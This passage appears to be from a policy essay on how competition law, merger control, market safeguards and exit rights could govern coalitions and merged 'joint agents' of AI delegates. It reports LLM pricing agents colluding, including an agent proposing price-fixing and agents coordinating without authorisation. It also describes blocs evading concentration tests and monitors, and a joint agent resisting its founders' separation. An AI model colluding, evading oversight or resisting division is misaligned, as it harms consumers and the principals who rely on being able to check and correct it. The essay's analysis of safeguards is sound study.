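Members of a secret bloc might need few credits to appear independent. They could join different clubs and vote against each other on matters none of them cared about, using one credit each time, then vote together on the one that mattered. Catching them would require detailed records of people's memberships and votes, which would make secret ballots difficult and bribery easier.

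The discount can also penalize people who have done nothing wrong. The Black voters Guinier wrote about voted together because they shared interests that the majority ignored, and a discount for similar votes would have weakened them further. It could also reduce the votes of strangers whose delegates run on the same model. That might encourage people to choose different models, but those who could afford only the cheapest one would lose influence.

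Any such system also needs a baseline for how often independent people would agree, and Jo and colleagues' finding about language models applies here too. If nearly everyone opposes a foolish proposal, their agreement isn't evidence of a bloc. A baseline that accounts for each proposal's popularity would avoid penalising people for such agreement, but a bloc large enough to make its own proposals popular would then look like ordinary public opinion.

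## Competition law applied to coalitions of delegates

A discount for similar votes makes a bloc less useful to its members. Competition law, which most countries already apply to companies, can forbid some combinations. It treats agreements and mergers separately, which matters for delegates because a coalition is much easier to dissolve than a joint agent.

The rules on agreements apply to rivals that stay separate. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade (Chambers, *Merger Control 2026*, 2026). Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Haulage companies that agree on a minimum price can't defend themselves by showing that the price was fair.

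Merger control applies when one company buys or combines with another. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids such deals if they may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Officials prefer to decide before the companies combine, because separating them afterwards is difficult. Mondaq's *US M&A Activity* (2026) describes a recent case in which the broadcaster Nexstar had already bought its rival TEGNA. A court ordered TEGNA to remain a separate, independently managed business until the case was decided, partly because integration could make the deal harder to undo. Waiting until after a merger to decide would be worse with delegates, because the originals shut down when the joint agent takes over.

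Some of the coalitions that Krier welcomes look like cartels, groups of rivals that fix prices together. If the 10,000 residents near a factory in his example were companies, they would probably break the law by setting a joint price, though the law might not treat residents as businesses. Neither set of rules would apply to a bloc that only votes, because both concern trade.

### Whether banning cartels leads to mergers

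If the law bans agreements but allows mergers, rivals that want to act together may merge instead. The United States came close to testing this in the 1890s. In E. C. Knight (1895), the Supreme Court refused to break up a combination of sugar refiners, and many lawyers concluded that mergers were legal. The court then ruled against two railway cartels in 1897 and 1898, and an appeals court ruled against six makers of iron pipe that had fixed prices. The number of manufacturing and mining firms that disappeared into mergers rose from 69 in 1897 to 303 in 1898 and 1,208 in 1899.

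Bittlingmayer (1984), in *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?*, argues that the rulings were an important cause. A merged company doesn't have to worry about members cheating, but he argues that these companies hadn't merged already because merging has costs too. For example, if rivals could gain £100 a year by acting together, a cartel that breaks down half the time would bring them £50. A merger would secure the full £100, but if it also made the business £60 a year more expensive to run, they would keep only £40, so they would prefer the cartel. Once the law bans cartels, the choice is between £40 and nothing, so they merge.

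There is direct evidence that some companies reasoned this way. After the pipe ruling, the trade paper *Iron Age* predicted that the decision would drive manufacturers to consolidate, and the pipe makers themselves merged that year. When the explosives company du Pont reorganised in 1903, its lawyers warned that its existing price agreements were illegal and advised it to rely on a single corporation. Charles Flint, who arranged many of the mergers, told a government commission that the laws against agreements had encouraged companies to merge. He pointed out that German courts upheld such agreements and that Germany had fewer combinations.

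But the government brought only seven cases against agreements between competitors from 1895 to 1899, when hundreds of cartels were probably operating. Britain also had a merger wave at about the same time, although its courts only refused to enforce price-fixing agreements and didn't punish them. Bittlingmayer replies that the American wave was sharper and involved much larger companies, and that businesses may have feared tougher enforcement than they got. He concedes that the timing of the mergers can't prove what caused them.

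The historian Naomi Lamoreaux's explanation in *The Great Merger Movement* depends much less on the courts. In her account, manufacturers had invested heavily in mass production before a deep depression began in 1893, and the price wars that followed were too severe for ordinary collusion to stop. When share prices recovered at the end of the decade, manufacturers tried to end the competition by merging whole industries.

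Both explanations hold that firms merged because their cartels had stopped working, but they differ over whether court rulings or price wars were mainly responsible. Delegates that could enforce their own contracts would avoid price wars, but they would still be subject to court rulings. Legal advice led some firms to replace their agreements with mergers, though we can't tell from the evidence how much of the merger wave would have happened anyway.

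American law kept this asymmetry for some time. Under the Supreme Court's 1911 ruling against Standard Oil, price-fixing agreements were illegal in themselves, while a merged company broke the law only if its purpose was to restrain trade (Lamoreaux 2019, *The Problem of Bigness*). Congress passed the Clayton Act three years later.

If a law for delegates banned coalitions and allowed mergers, Ruth would lose the form of cooperation that leaves her with a delegate of her own. How strongly this would push delegates to merge depends on the drawbacks of merging. Flint thought local managers worked less hard once their plants belonged to a larger company, which is one of the agency costs that Dai expects AIs to avoid. If Dai is right, many delegates would merge even where coalitions were legal, and merger control would be the more important tool. If merging has such drawbacks for delegates too,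 banning coalitions could lead them to merge when they otherwise wouldn't, as in the £100 example. In either case, it would be a mistake to ban coalitions without controlling mergers at least as strictly.

### Measuring concentration among delegates

Merger officials often start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds the results. Squaring gives large companies much more weight in the total. The table applies the index to 100 delegates with equal shares.

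| Arrangement | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 100 × 1² | 100 |
| One bloc of 30 | 30² + 70 × 1² | 970 |
| Two blocs of 30 | 2 × 30² + 40 × 1² | 1,840 |

Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, American officials presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. If two blocs of 30 delegates form one after the other, and each delegate has 1% of the market, each bloc raises the index by 870, but only the second takes it above 1,800. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the previous guidelines set the limits at 200 and 2,500, under which neither bloc would have been presumed illegal.

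WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that the Trump administration's antitrust officials confirmed in February 2025 that they would keep the guidelines from the previous administration. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current. Companies can rebut the presumption. Critics of the draft version argued in PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far* that market shares should decide a case only in exceptional circumstances.

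A bloc of delegates could avoid the 100-point test by admitting one member at a time. When one delegate joins a bloc of size *b*, the index rises by 2*b*, because (*b* + 1)² − *b*² − 1 = 2*b*. The bloc can therefore reach 51 of the 100 delegates before any single step raises the index by more than 100 points. The American guidelines let officials consider a series of mergers as a whole, and a regulator of delegates would need the same power.

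It would also have to decide which shares to measure. For companies, the index usually uses shares of sales. For delegates, it could use shares of money, computing power or votes, but it is a poor guide to voting power. Two rival blocs of 50 delegates each produce an index of 5,000, though neither can win a vote alone. A bloc of 51 facing 49 separate delegates wins every vote, yet the index is only 2,650. For votes, a measure like Banzhaf's, based on how often each bloc decides the result, would be more useful.

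In bargaining, the relevant market depends on whose consent the other side needs. Suppose a haulage company wants to drive through a town of 100 people, 30 of whom have formed a bloc. If only 40 residents live along the route and all 30 members are among them, the bloc holds 75 per cent of the consents the company wants to buy, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is almost 5,700. Delegates that can form a different coalition for every deal would create a new market to measure each time.

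Companies also face competition from new entrants, which voting blocs don't. About a third of the American combinations that Lamoreaux studied started with more than 70 per cent of their markets, but most lost ground quickly because their higher prices attracted new competitors. Nobody can start a business that supplies extra votes. If a bloc of 51 wins every vote in a town of 100, newcomers can weaken it only by moving to the town.

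Regulators can look at a bloc's conduct as well as its size. In the early 1870s, railways planned to give a chosen group of oil refiners discounts on their own shipments and a payment for every barrel their competitors shipped. The plan collapsed, but while it seemed likely to go ahead, John D. Rockefeller of Standard Oil persuaded the other refiners in Cleveland to sell to him for less than they thought their businesses were worth. Outsiders often gain when their rivals merge (the merger paradox), but this threat made staying out dangerous. A bloc of delegates could do something similar by persuading a computing supplier to charge non-members more. A rule against such deals would protect outsiders without limiting how large a bloc could grow by serving its members well.

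### Collusion without instructions

These rules assume that somebody has decided to combine, but agents can learn to keep prices high without any such decision. In a 2020 experiment, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After a very large number of rounds, they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war.

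Pricing agents built on language models need much less practice to reach high prices. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that agents built on GPT-4 did so quickly. Small changes in their instructions, none of which mentioned collusion, affected how high the prices went.

Later experiments let agents talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages, and that some models were more inclined to collude than others. In a 2026 test by Andon Labs, agents running competing vending machines were told to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balances. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a price agreement to its competitors.

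Collusion may be harder for agents that differ from one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that prices rose less when some agents were more patient than others or had access to different data. This suggests that delegates for people with varied circumstances might collude less readily than copies of one company's pricing agent, though delegates that can pay one another could overcome some of these differences. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that one developer's agents had coordinated without authorisation. Those agents had no separate principals with conflicting interests, so the finding is weak evidence about personal delegates.

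In most of these experiments, an agent that colluded was doing what its instructions rewarded. A loyal delegate seeking the best price for Ruth has the same incentive, so training it to be more loyal wouldn't stop it from colluding. The law therefore has to specify, for both the delegate and its supplier, what the delegate may not do on her behalf.

### When there is no agreement to prohibit

American law generally allows companies to charge the same high price if each decides independently. To punish them for price fixing, a court needs evidence of an agreement. Two delegates that can read each other's code could get the benefits of an agreement without making one. Omar's delegate might publish a program that refuses private deals with the haulage company as long as Ines's program does too, and her delegate might then publish a matching one. The two programs form a program equilibrium, even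 though neither delegate has messaged the other or signed anything.

A judge might still call the first program an offer and the second an acceptance. EU law could probably cover the pair more easily, since publishing code for a rival to read looks much like a concerted practice. Competition law would be harder to apply to two delegates that run on the same model and can each predict what the other will do without reading anything. A ban on coordination would then have to require each delegate to act as if it couldn't make that prediction.

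Lawmakers have started to regulate shared software and data instead of looking only for an agreement between competitors. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to keep rents high. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using such data to calculate current rents and would train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

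California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing others to adopt the prices the software recommends.

Rules like these could apply to a supplier whose model serves both Ruth and Ines. If the supplier knows the lowest payment each would accept for night access, it could use one woman's figure to advise the other. A regulator could require the supplier to keep their records separate. But a strict ban on sharing information would also block the inspections and conditional disclosures that let honest delegates trust each other. The law would need to distinguish proving that Ines has a parking space to rent from telling all her competitors what she will charge for it.

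### Coalitions worth allowing

Workers who refuse to work for less than an agreed wage are fixing a price, and so are farmers who sell their milk together, but American law makes exceptions for both. The Clayton Act exempts labour unions, and the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers market their produce through cooperatives. To qualify, a cooperative must either give each member one vote or limit its dividends to 8 per cent a year, and the agriculture secretary can act against it if it raises prices unduly.

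Delegates may need similar exemptions, because people whose agents are weaker than a corporation's have good reason to bargain together. But the American labour exemption is meant for employees and generally doesn't protect independent contractors. People who sell access to their street or power from their batteries are closer to contractors. The European Commission decided in 2022 that some self-employed people whose position is similar to that of employees may bargain collectively. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that in February 2026 American officials asked for comments on possible new guidance for collaboration between competitors, including algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labour collaborations.

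Some coalitions also solve problems that competition can't. In Bittlingmayer's example, three strangers want to go to the airport and would pay $7 each. There are two cabs, each with room for two passengers, and a trip costs the driver $6 however many it carries. The best result is for both cabs to go, since the passengers value the trips at $21 and the drivers' costs are $12. But if the drivers compete, the fare falls to $3 and one gives up. The other can then charge $7, which brings the first one back, and the bidding starts again. The drivers could end this by agreeing on a fare, the passengers by bargaining as a group, or the city by setting the price. A ban on every agreement would rule out the first two.

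A coalition that is exempted from competition law because it is weak can keep the exemption after it becomes strong. A coalition of 10,000 residents may need joint bargaining to protect itself from a factory, but it could later use the same power against a family that wants to open a small workshop. Regulators could limit an exemption to deals with much larger parties and withdraw it once the coalition became the stronger side. They could also withdraw it if the members replaced their separate delegates with a joint agent. This would discourage merging, the reverse of the incentive that American companies faced in 1899.

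### Rules built into the market

Courts take years to decide cases, which is too slow for flash coalitions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, including Krier, 2025) proposes building many safeguards into the market where agents deal with each other. Its main concern is that many limited agents could together acquire general intelligence before any single agent does, perhaps without anyone noticing. Several of its proposals would also restrain blocs of delegates.

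Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an identity that it couldn't forge, linked to its legal owner, and a tamper-proof record of its transactions. Software would search these records for suspicious patterns, such as money moving in circles or supposedly independent agents fixing prices, and for groups of agents forming a stable, unusually close-knit core. If a group began to monopolise computing resources, automatic circuit breakers could raise its costs, slow it down, or stop all but essential activity until someone had investigated. Some of the triggers would be secret and would change, because Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to stay just below any limit they know about.

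Agents would also have to deposit a stake before taking on important tasks, and would lose it if an independent overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. The stake might have to be large to deter collusion. If a delegate can gain £100 by colluding and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and having to repay it, the stake must be more than £900. A corporation could easily afford that, but Ruth might not, so the rule could exclude the people who most need a coalition.

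Another proposal is a tiny tax on dealings between agents, to discourage floods of messages and rapid-fire negotiating tactics. This would make it more expensive to reject millions of offers while holding out for a better share. But a joint agent could weigh its principals' interests against each other without paying the tax, because it would have no other agent to deal with. The tax would therefore favour mergers, as bans on agreements between separate companies may have done. A regulator could avoid this by basing the charge on the number of principals an agent serves or the computing power it controls.

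Tomašev and colleagues recommend measures of the second kind. They want no agent, owner or group of agents to gather an outsized amount of power and computing resources, and suggest taxes on excessive or dangerous accumulation. Such a limit would treat coalitions and mergers alike, so delegates couldn't avoid it by choosing one over the other. They also acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. A market for limited agents might fail to contain superintelligent delegates, which could find ways to coordinate that its monitors weren't designed to recognise.

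### An enforcer strong enough to act

None of these rules works if the largest bloc can ignore them. In 1896, Standard Oil gave $250,000 to a campaign against a presidential candidate. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, had won a suit to dissolve the company in 1892, despite a warning from a powerful figure in his own party that the case could damage his political future. A later attorney general claimed that Watson had also been offered bribes, though nobody has proved it.

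A bloc of superintelligent delegates could put far more pressure on an official, or persuade him that it had done nothing wrong. The enforcer would therefore need AIs that could at least understand what the bloc was doing, and enough control over computers or property to make it comply. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture such an enforcer and use it as a weapon. An enforcer strong enough to defeat every possible bloc might itself be a singleton.

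Enforcement would be easier while blocs were small. An enforcer that blocks a merger of 30 delegates needs much less power than one that has to break up a bloc of 60. Several enforcers would also be harder to capture than one. In the Nexstar case, federal officials had allowed the merger, but a group of states and a private company persuaded the court to intervene. Each enforcer would, however, need the resources to investigate on its own, preferably with a different model.

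A bloc of delegates could also move its computers to a country with weaker rules. After losing in Ohio, Standard Oil dissolved its trust and reorganised as a holding company in New Jersey, which had recently relaxed its corporate law. It kept its monopoly until the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. A bloc could move much faster than Standard Oil did. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want international agreements that leave no safe havens, which would require rival governments to let others check what their own most powerful agents were doing.

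## Leaving a joint agent

When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, the company still consisted of refineries, pipelines and regional businesses with their own managers, and these became 34 independent companies. A joint agent might contain no such parts. To undo a merger, someone would have to give each founder back an agent with its own goals, along with a share of the resources and the privacy the founder gave up by joining.

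### What founders could get back

The agent is the easiest of these to restore, because Ruth's delegate is software and she could store a copy on the day of the merger. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that digital error correction could preserve a mind's values without loss for millions of years, and that copies kept in many places would survive any local accident. Ruth could also publish a fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.

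But the copy would know only what her delegate knew on that day. After ten years, it would have missed ten years of Ruth's life and would face much newer agents. Britain had a milder form of this problem when it voted to leave the European Union in 2016. It still had its own government and courts, but the EU had negotiated its trade deals for over 40 years, so Britain had few experienced trade negotiators. If the joint agent also had the file, it could try out offers on copies of Ruth's delegate until it found the worst offer they would accept. She might do better with a new delegate from another supplier.

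The goals of Ruth's delegate matter less, because its main goal was to serve her, and she can tell a new delegate what she wants now. But the joint agent may have influenced what she wants by choosing her news, her doctor and much else. A stored copy could at least remind her what she used to care about.

A large shared battery that replaced three home batteries is harder to divide than money. The founders could record what each of them contributed, but they would also need a rule for dividing what the joint agent earned. Suppose Ruth put in £20,000 and Omar £80,000, and the joint agent turned this into £300,000. Ruth gets £60,000 if they divide everything in proportion to their contributions, but £120,000 if they take back their contributions and split the profit evenly. Unless they choose a rule before merging, each will argue for the one that pays them more.

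A member who leaves a joint agent can't take back the information it has learned. If the joint agent has learned the lowest payment Ruth would accept for night access, Omar's next delegate may inherit that knowledge. The joint agent could delete its records of Ruth, but she couldn't be sure that no copies existed, and training might have spread what it learned about her throughout its network. Some secrets go out of date, such as what a parking space was worth to her ten years ago, but her medical history doesn't. Her best protection is to limit what the joint agent learns. A separate system could hold her records and answer only the questions a decision requires, although the joint agent would then coordinate less well.

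### Why a joint agent might refuse to divide

A joint agent can resist division without any desire to survive. Suppose staying together gives Ruth a utility of 4 and Omar 9, while separating would give Ruth 6 and Omar 5. If the joint agent weights their utilities equally, it scores staying together at 6.5 and separating at 5.5, so it will try to prevent the separation even though Ruth would be better off alone.

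The founders could include a right to leave in the joint agent's goal, but they would have to word it carefully. If the joint agent scored points for releasing a founder who asked to go, it might gain by provoking Ruth into asking. If it lost points for refusing a request, it might gain by preventing one, for example by hiding from Ruth how well she could do elsewhere. Corrigibility researchers have the same problem with off switches. One of their ideas is to adjust an AI's goal so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone switches it off, but such an AI has no reason to keep the switch working.

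It would be safer to keep the decision away from the joint agent. A separate system could hold the keys to part of the founders' money and machines, and release Ruth's share when she asked. This works only if the joint agent can't overpower that system or persuade whoever runs it.

### Exit as protection

When an organisation is getting worse, its members can leave, or they can complain and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice. The threat of exit can make managers listen, but exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality may be the first to go. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they were losing business to lorries. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to road transport.

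If Ruth couldn't leave the joint agent, she would have only voice, meaning she could object to its decisions, and she would no longer have a delegate to argue for her. If founders could leave, those who could afford good new delegates might go first, and the rest would lose the group's most effective critics. *Exit Clauses in Federal Systems* summarises Martijn Huysmans's view that a logic of exit and voice lies behind the EU's exit clause. He suggests that countries that are very different from each other may refuse to join a voluntary federation unless they can leave it.

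James Buchanan and Roger Faith argued in 1987 that the possibility of secession limits how much a ruling group can take from everyone else. Suppose Ruth has £8,000 a year inside a union before the ruling group taxes her, and could have £5,000 outside. The group can take up to £3,000 before she leaves. Rota-Graziosi points out in *The Theory of `Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)* (2006) that they overlooked how separation changes markets and therefore private incomes. If leaving would also cost Ruth £1,000 in lost trade, the group can take up to £4,000.

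People who secede from a state usually have to take territory with them, but someone who leaves a joint agent could stay in her house. MacDonald and Potts (2016), in *Cryptosecession and the limits of taxation*, model citizens who can switch governments without moving. In their model, governments exploit people less as switching becomes easier, and eventually stop.

A right to leave can also make a union possible. *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* (Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner, 2025) models two states that produce more together than apart. Each year, one state controls the joint budget and proposes how to divide it. The other can accept the proposal or cause a deadlock, which is costly for both.

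To apply this to delegates, suppose Ruth and Omar would each have £5,000 a year alone and £12,000 between them if they joined, but a deadlock after joining would leave each with £3,000. Whoever is in control offers the other £3,000 and keeps £9,000. If Omar is in control 75 per cent of the time, Ruth can expect only £4,500 a year, so she refuses to join. Omar could promise her more, but he would have no reason to keep the promise once she had joined.

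Now suppose either of them can leave at a one-off cost of £1,000, and both value each year 90 per cent as much as the one before. When Omar is in control, he has to offer Ruth about £3,710 to keep her from leaving. She can then expect about £5,030 a year, so she joins, and Omar gets £6,970 instead of £5,000. Both gain from her right to leave, although she never uses it. With this right, Ruth joins if Omar is in control less than 80 per cent of the time, whereas without it she would join only if he were in control at most two thirds of the time.

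The model fits a bloc better than a merger. If the founders have verified that the joint agent will always use the agreed weights, Omar can't take control of the budget. A right to leave would then protect Ruth mainly against mistakes in the verification or in the weights. The right would also lose its value if leaving became too difficult. Leventoglu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason few federal constitutions allow secession, whereas 60 per cent of a sample of 142 treaties had an exit clause. States that would join only with a right to leave may expect the federation's ties to become too deep for them to leave, and so never join. Delegates that specialised after joining a network could have the same problem.

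### Exit as a threat

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that constitutions should not include a right to secede, even if secession is sometimes justified. He thought members would use the right to extract concessions. Any ordinary dispute could turn into one about whether the union should continue, and members would have less reason to compromise or to plan for a shared future.

Suppose Ruth could spend £100 on a cable that would earn £150, but only while Omar's solar panels remain connected to it. If both are bound to the project, they can split the £50 profit. If Omar can leave, he can wait until Ruth has paid and then threaten to go unless he gets half of the £150. Ruth would then lose £25, so she doesn't build the cable. This is the hold-up problem that leads companies to merge, and a right to leave the joint agent would bring it back.

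Sunstein preferred to protect minorities through local self-government, entrenched rights, courts, and checks and balances rather than a right to secede. Leventoglu and colleagues reply that these protections can replace that right if they make power more equal, but that a list of rights covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Courts may also fail to enforce the listed rights. Someone who can leave doesn't have to predict how others will mistreat her, and she doesn't impose her decision on those who stay.

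Both arguments depend on which founders have a workable alternative to the joint agent. Being able to leave protects a weak founder only if she could manage alone, while a strong founder can threaten to leave even if no one has treated him badly.

### What a right to leave costs

Economists study this trade-off with models of limited commitment, in which people share their good and bad luck but can leave. Suppose Ruth and Omar's joint agent has £10,000 a year and gives them £5,000 each. At first, neither could get more than £3,000 a year alone. Then demand for the power from Ruth's batteries rises permanently, and she could get £6,000 a year alone.

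If she can't leave, they still get £5,000 each. If she can, the joint agent has to give her £6,000, which leaves Omar with £4,000. He stays, because he would have only £3,000 alone. But when they merged, neither knew whose batteries would become valuable, and the merger was meant to insure both against being the unlucky one.

The lost insurance is worth more the further their fortunes diverge. If each is equally likely to be the lucky one, and utility is the square root of income, an even chance of £6,000 or £4,000 is worth about as much as a certain £4,950. The right to leave then costs each of them about £50 a year. If the lucky one could get £7,000 alone, the other would be left with £3,000, and the cost would rise to about £210 a year each. Above £7,000, no division would keep both of them in the merger, because the unlucky one could do better alone than with what was left.

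To keep Ruth, the joint agent has to pay her the full £6,000 only if her opportunity lasts. If the opportunity lasted one year and she could never rejoin, she would gain £1,000 that year by leaving and lose £2,000 every year after that. She would therefore stay for £5,000.

In *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, Kocherlakota (1993) gives an example in which temporary luck is enough to end equal sharing. Each year, a fair coin toss decides which of two people receives all the money and which receives nothing. Both have square-root utilities and value next year half as much as this year. If the amount is £10,000 a year, sharing it equally gives each person a total utility of about 141, counting future years. The winner of this year's toss could instead keep everything and never share again. That would give him 100 now and an expected 50 from future years, for a total of 150,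 so he leaves.

The most even division he would accept gives him £6,400 and the loser £3,600, which brings his total to exactly 150. If both valued next year at least 59 per cent as much as this one, equal sharing would survive. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) finds more generally that sufficiently patient people eventually share their risks fully, while less patient people never do. Patient delegates might therefore be able to insure their principals against temporary bad luck without merging. Patience would not solve the problem with Ruth's batteries, because she could do better alone every year.

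Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (1997), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, extend work that includes Thomas and Worrall's 1988 model of unenforceable contracts. They find that the best arrangement changes people's shares only when someone would otherwise leave, and then as little as possible. The new shares stay in place until someone else would otherwise leave. If Ruth had won a larger share and her opportunity later disappeared, she would keep that share until Omar had a good enough reason to leave.

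They tested the model on ten years of data from three villages in southern India, where farmers helped each other after bad harvests without legal contracts. Overall, it explained household consumption better than models that assume full insurance or none, though it predicted more insurance than the villagers had. In the model, penalties for breaking an arrangement make fuller insurance possible, and social disapproval may be such a penalty in a village.

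Founders could set the penalty in advance as an exit fee equal to what the other side loses. If Ruth leaves, Omar's income falls from £5,000 to £3,000, so she would owe him £2,000 a year. She wouldn't leave for £6,000, because she would keep only £4,000 of it. If she could get £8,000 alone, she would leave, pay Omar, and have £6,000. Omar would have £5,000 either way, so he would keep his insurance.

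Someone would have to estimate Omar's loss, and he would have reason to exaggerate it. If he had been cheating Ruth, a fee based on his actual income would also compensate him for no longer being able to cheat her. The founders could instead base the fee on the shares they agreed at the start, and waive it if the joint agent had departed from those shares.

### Three exit rules in use

Countries, companies and online organisations have each found a different way to let members out.

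| | Article 50 of the EU treaty | Shareholders' appraisal rights | Ragequit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When members can leave | At any time | When their company merges | At any time, except after some votes |
| How long it takes | Two years, unless the parties agree otherwise | Often years, in court | Almost no time |
| What they take | Whatever they negotiate | The cash value of their shares | Their share of the funds |

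Under Article 50, a country that gives notice leaves the EU after two years, even without an agreement on terms, unless it and all the other members extend the deadline. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020 after several extensions. The deadline prevents the other members from holding a country forever, but it also puts pressure on a country that would suffer more than the others if it left without an agreement. A joint agent could do a great deal in two years to make a founder's departure harder. A shorter notice period would limit this, but would give the founder less time to build a working delegate.

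In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders who object to a merger can ask a court to set a fair value for their shares, which the company must pay in cash. The value excludes anything the merger adds. This appraisal right expires soon after the merger, so it wouldn't help a founder who changed her mind years later. Courts also find it difficult to set the value. When Hewlett-Packard bought Aruba Networks in 2015, it paid $24.67 a share. A judge later decided that the objectors' shares were worth $17.13, and Delaware's supreme court changed this to $19.10. Ruth's share of a joint agent might be even harder to value, since nobody trades such shares.

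A rule called ragequit lets members leave with their part of a shared fund without negotiating or valuing it. Moloch DAO, which began in 2019 to fund work on the Ethereum blockchain, holds its money in a program that lets members give up their shares and withdraw the same proportion of the funds. A member with 10 of 100 shares takes 10 per cent. After each vote, members who didn't support the proposal have a waiting period in which they can leave before it takes effect. If a majority votes to give itself all the money, the minority can withdraw its part first. The program carries out withdrawals without anyone's permission, and Ruth would need the same from a joint agent.

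Ragequit works because the funds are digital tokens that a program can divide exactly. Ragequit couldn't divide a power station or return a secret. It can also encourage too many people to leave. Nouns DAO introduced a related rule in 2023, and holders of more than half its tokens soon left with about $27 million. Some had bought tokens for less than the share of the funds they could withdraw, to profit from the difference. Moloch's original program partly guarded against mass departures by cancelling a proposal if so many members left that the cost to those who stayed would more than triple.

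### Expiry dates, stages and stored copies

Founders could also agree that the merger will end after a fixed term, such as five years, unless all of them renew it. If Ruth's batteries became valuable in the third year, Omar would keep his £5,000 until the end of the fifth, and they would then renegotiate. A longer term would give them more insurance, but if the joint agent turned out to be bad, they would be stuck with it for longer. Any fixed term would also give founders less reason to invest in anything that pays off after it ends.

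A joint agent with an expiry date may still never be divided. The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002 after 50 years, and the wider European institutions took over its work. A joint agent might similarly make renewal the only practical choice. The founders could guard against this by separating for one month each year to test whether they still can.

Merging in stages would let the founders learn from small mistakes. They could start with electricity, then add savings, and leave medical decisions to separate delegates until they had seen how the joint agent behaved. Because they can never take back information, they should share the most sensitive records last. But each stage makes leaving a little harder, and the founders might accept a series of small steps they would have refused as a single merger.

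People could also use the copies they store for a separation to check on the joint agent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AI that enforces a constitution, where people reload the original version to check that its successors still follow their original goals. Ruth could wake a copy of her delegate each year, show it the joint agent's decisions, and ask whether it would still recommend the merger. This would give her back some of the influence she lost by merging.

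The other founders might distrust a copy that only Ruth controlled, since it could help her cheat. If the joint agent kept the copy, Ruth couldn't rely on it. A third party, if one existed, could store everyone's copies under the same rules. A usable copy also improves Ruth's outside option, so it has the same drawback as a right to leave.

### Institutions that could last indefinitely

Founders who regret a merger may expect it to decay eventually, as human empires and companies have. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove this hope. Their argument has three steps:

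1. AI systems could store detailed values without losing any information.
2. An institution staffed by such systems could keep pursuing those values. It could consult reset copies of the original AI about difficult cases, and retest its staff often.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

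The institution would also have to watch everyone else closely enough to stop rivals from forming. Forethought says this includes watching people who might leave the institution's territory to settle empty parts of space, so the last way to leave could disappear too.

Forethought also expects AI to remove the limit that death has placed on how long any set of values can stay in power. A joint agent could go on serving a stored description of Omar's wishes after he died. People born after the merger would be worse off than Ruth, because they would never have had a separate delegate to store.

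AIs that keep learning may change their values, as people do. To guard against this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that many AIs with slightly different experiences could vote on each decision. If each of 11 AIs independently has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted in the same direction, the chance that most of them have drifted that way is about 0.03 per cent. But if the drift comes from a design flaw they share, it could affect all 11 together, and the chance stays at 10 per cent. The institution could also avoid new ideas that might change its values, but it would then give up some progress in philosophy and perhaps technology.

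Another reply is that careful reflection may eventually lead every institution to similar values. The early choice of values would then matter much less, except in institutions that refused to reflect. It is also unclear how to make AI systems pursue intended goals at all, though failing to do so would probably leave AIs with unintended goals in charge rather than return power to people.

Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument on his blog Cold Takes, but later admitted that it was "pretty hand-wavy" and that the blog Overcoming Bias had criticised it for this. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more detailed, but it claims only that such institutions are feasible. It accepts that almost nobody may want to create one that they couldn't later change.

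They also point out that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. Founders could therefore build a joint agent that always protected their right to divide it, even if a later majority wanted to abolish that right. But the right would be of little use to anyone who could no longer live outside the joint agent.
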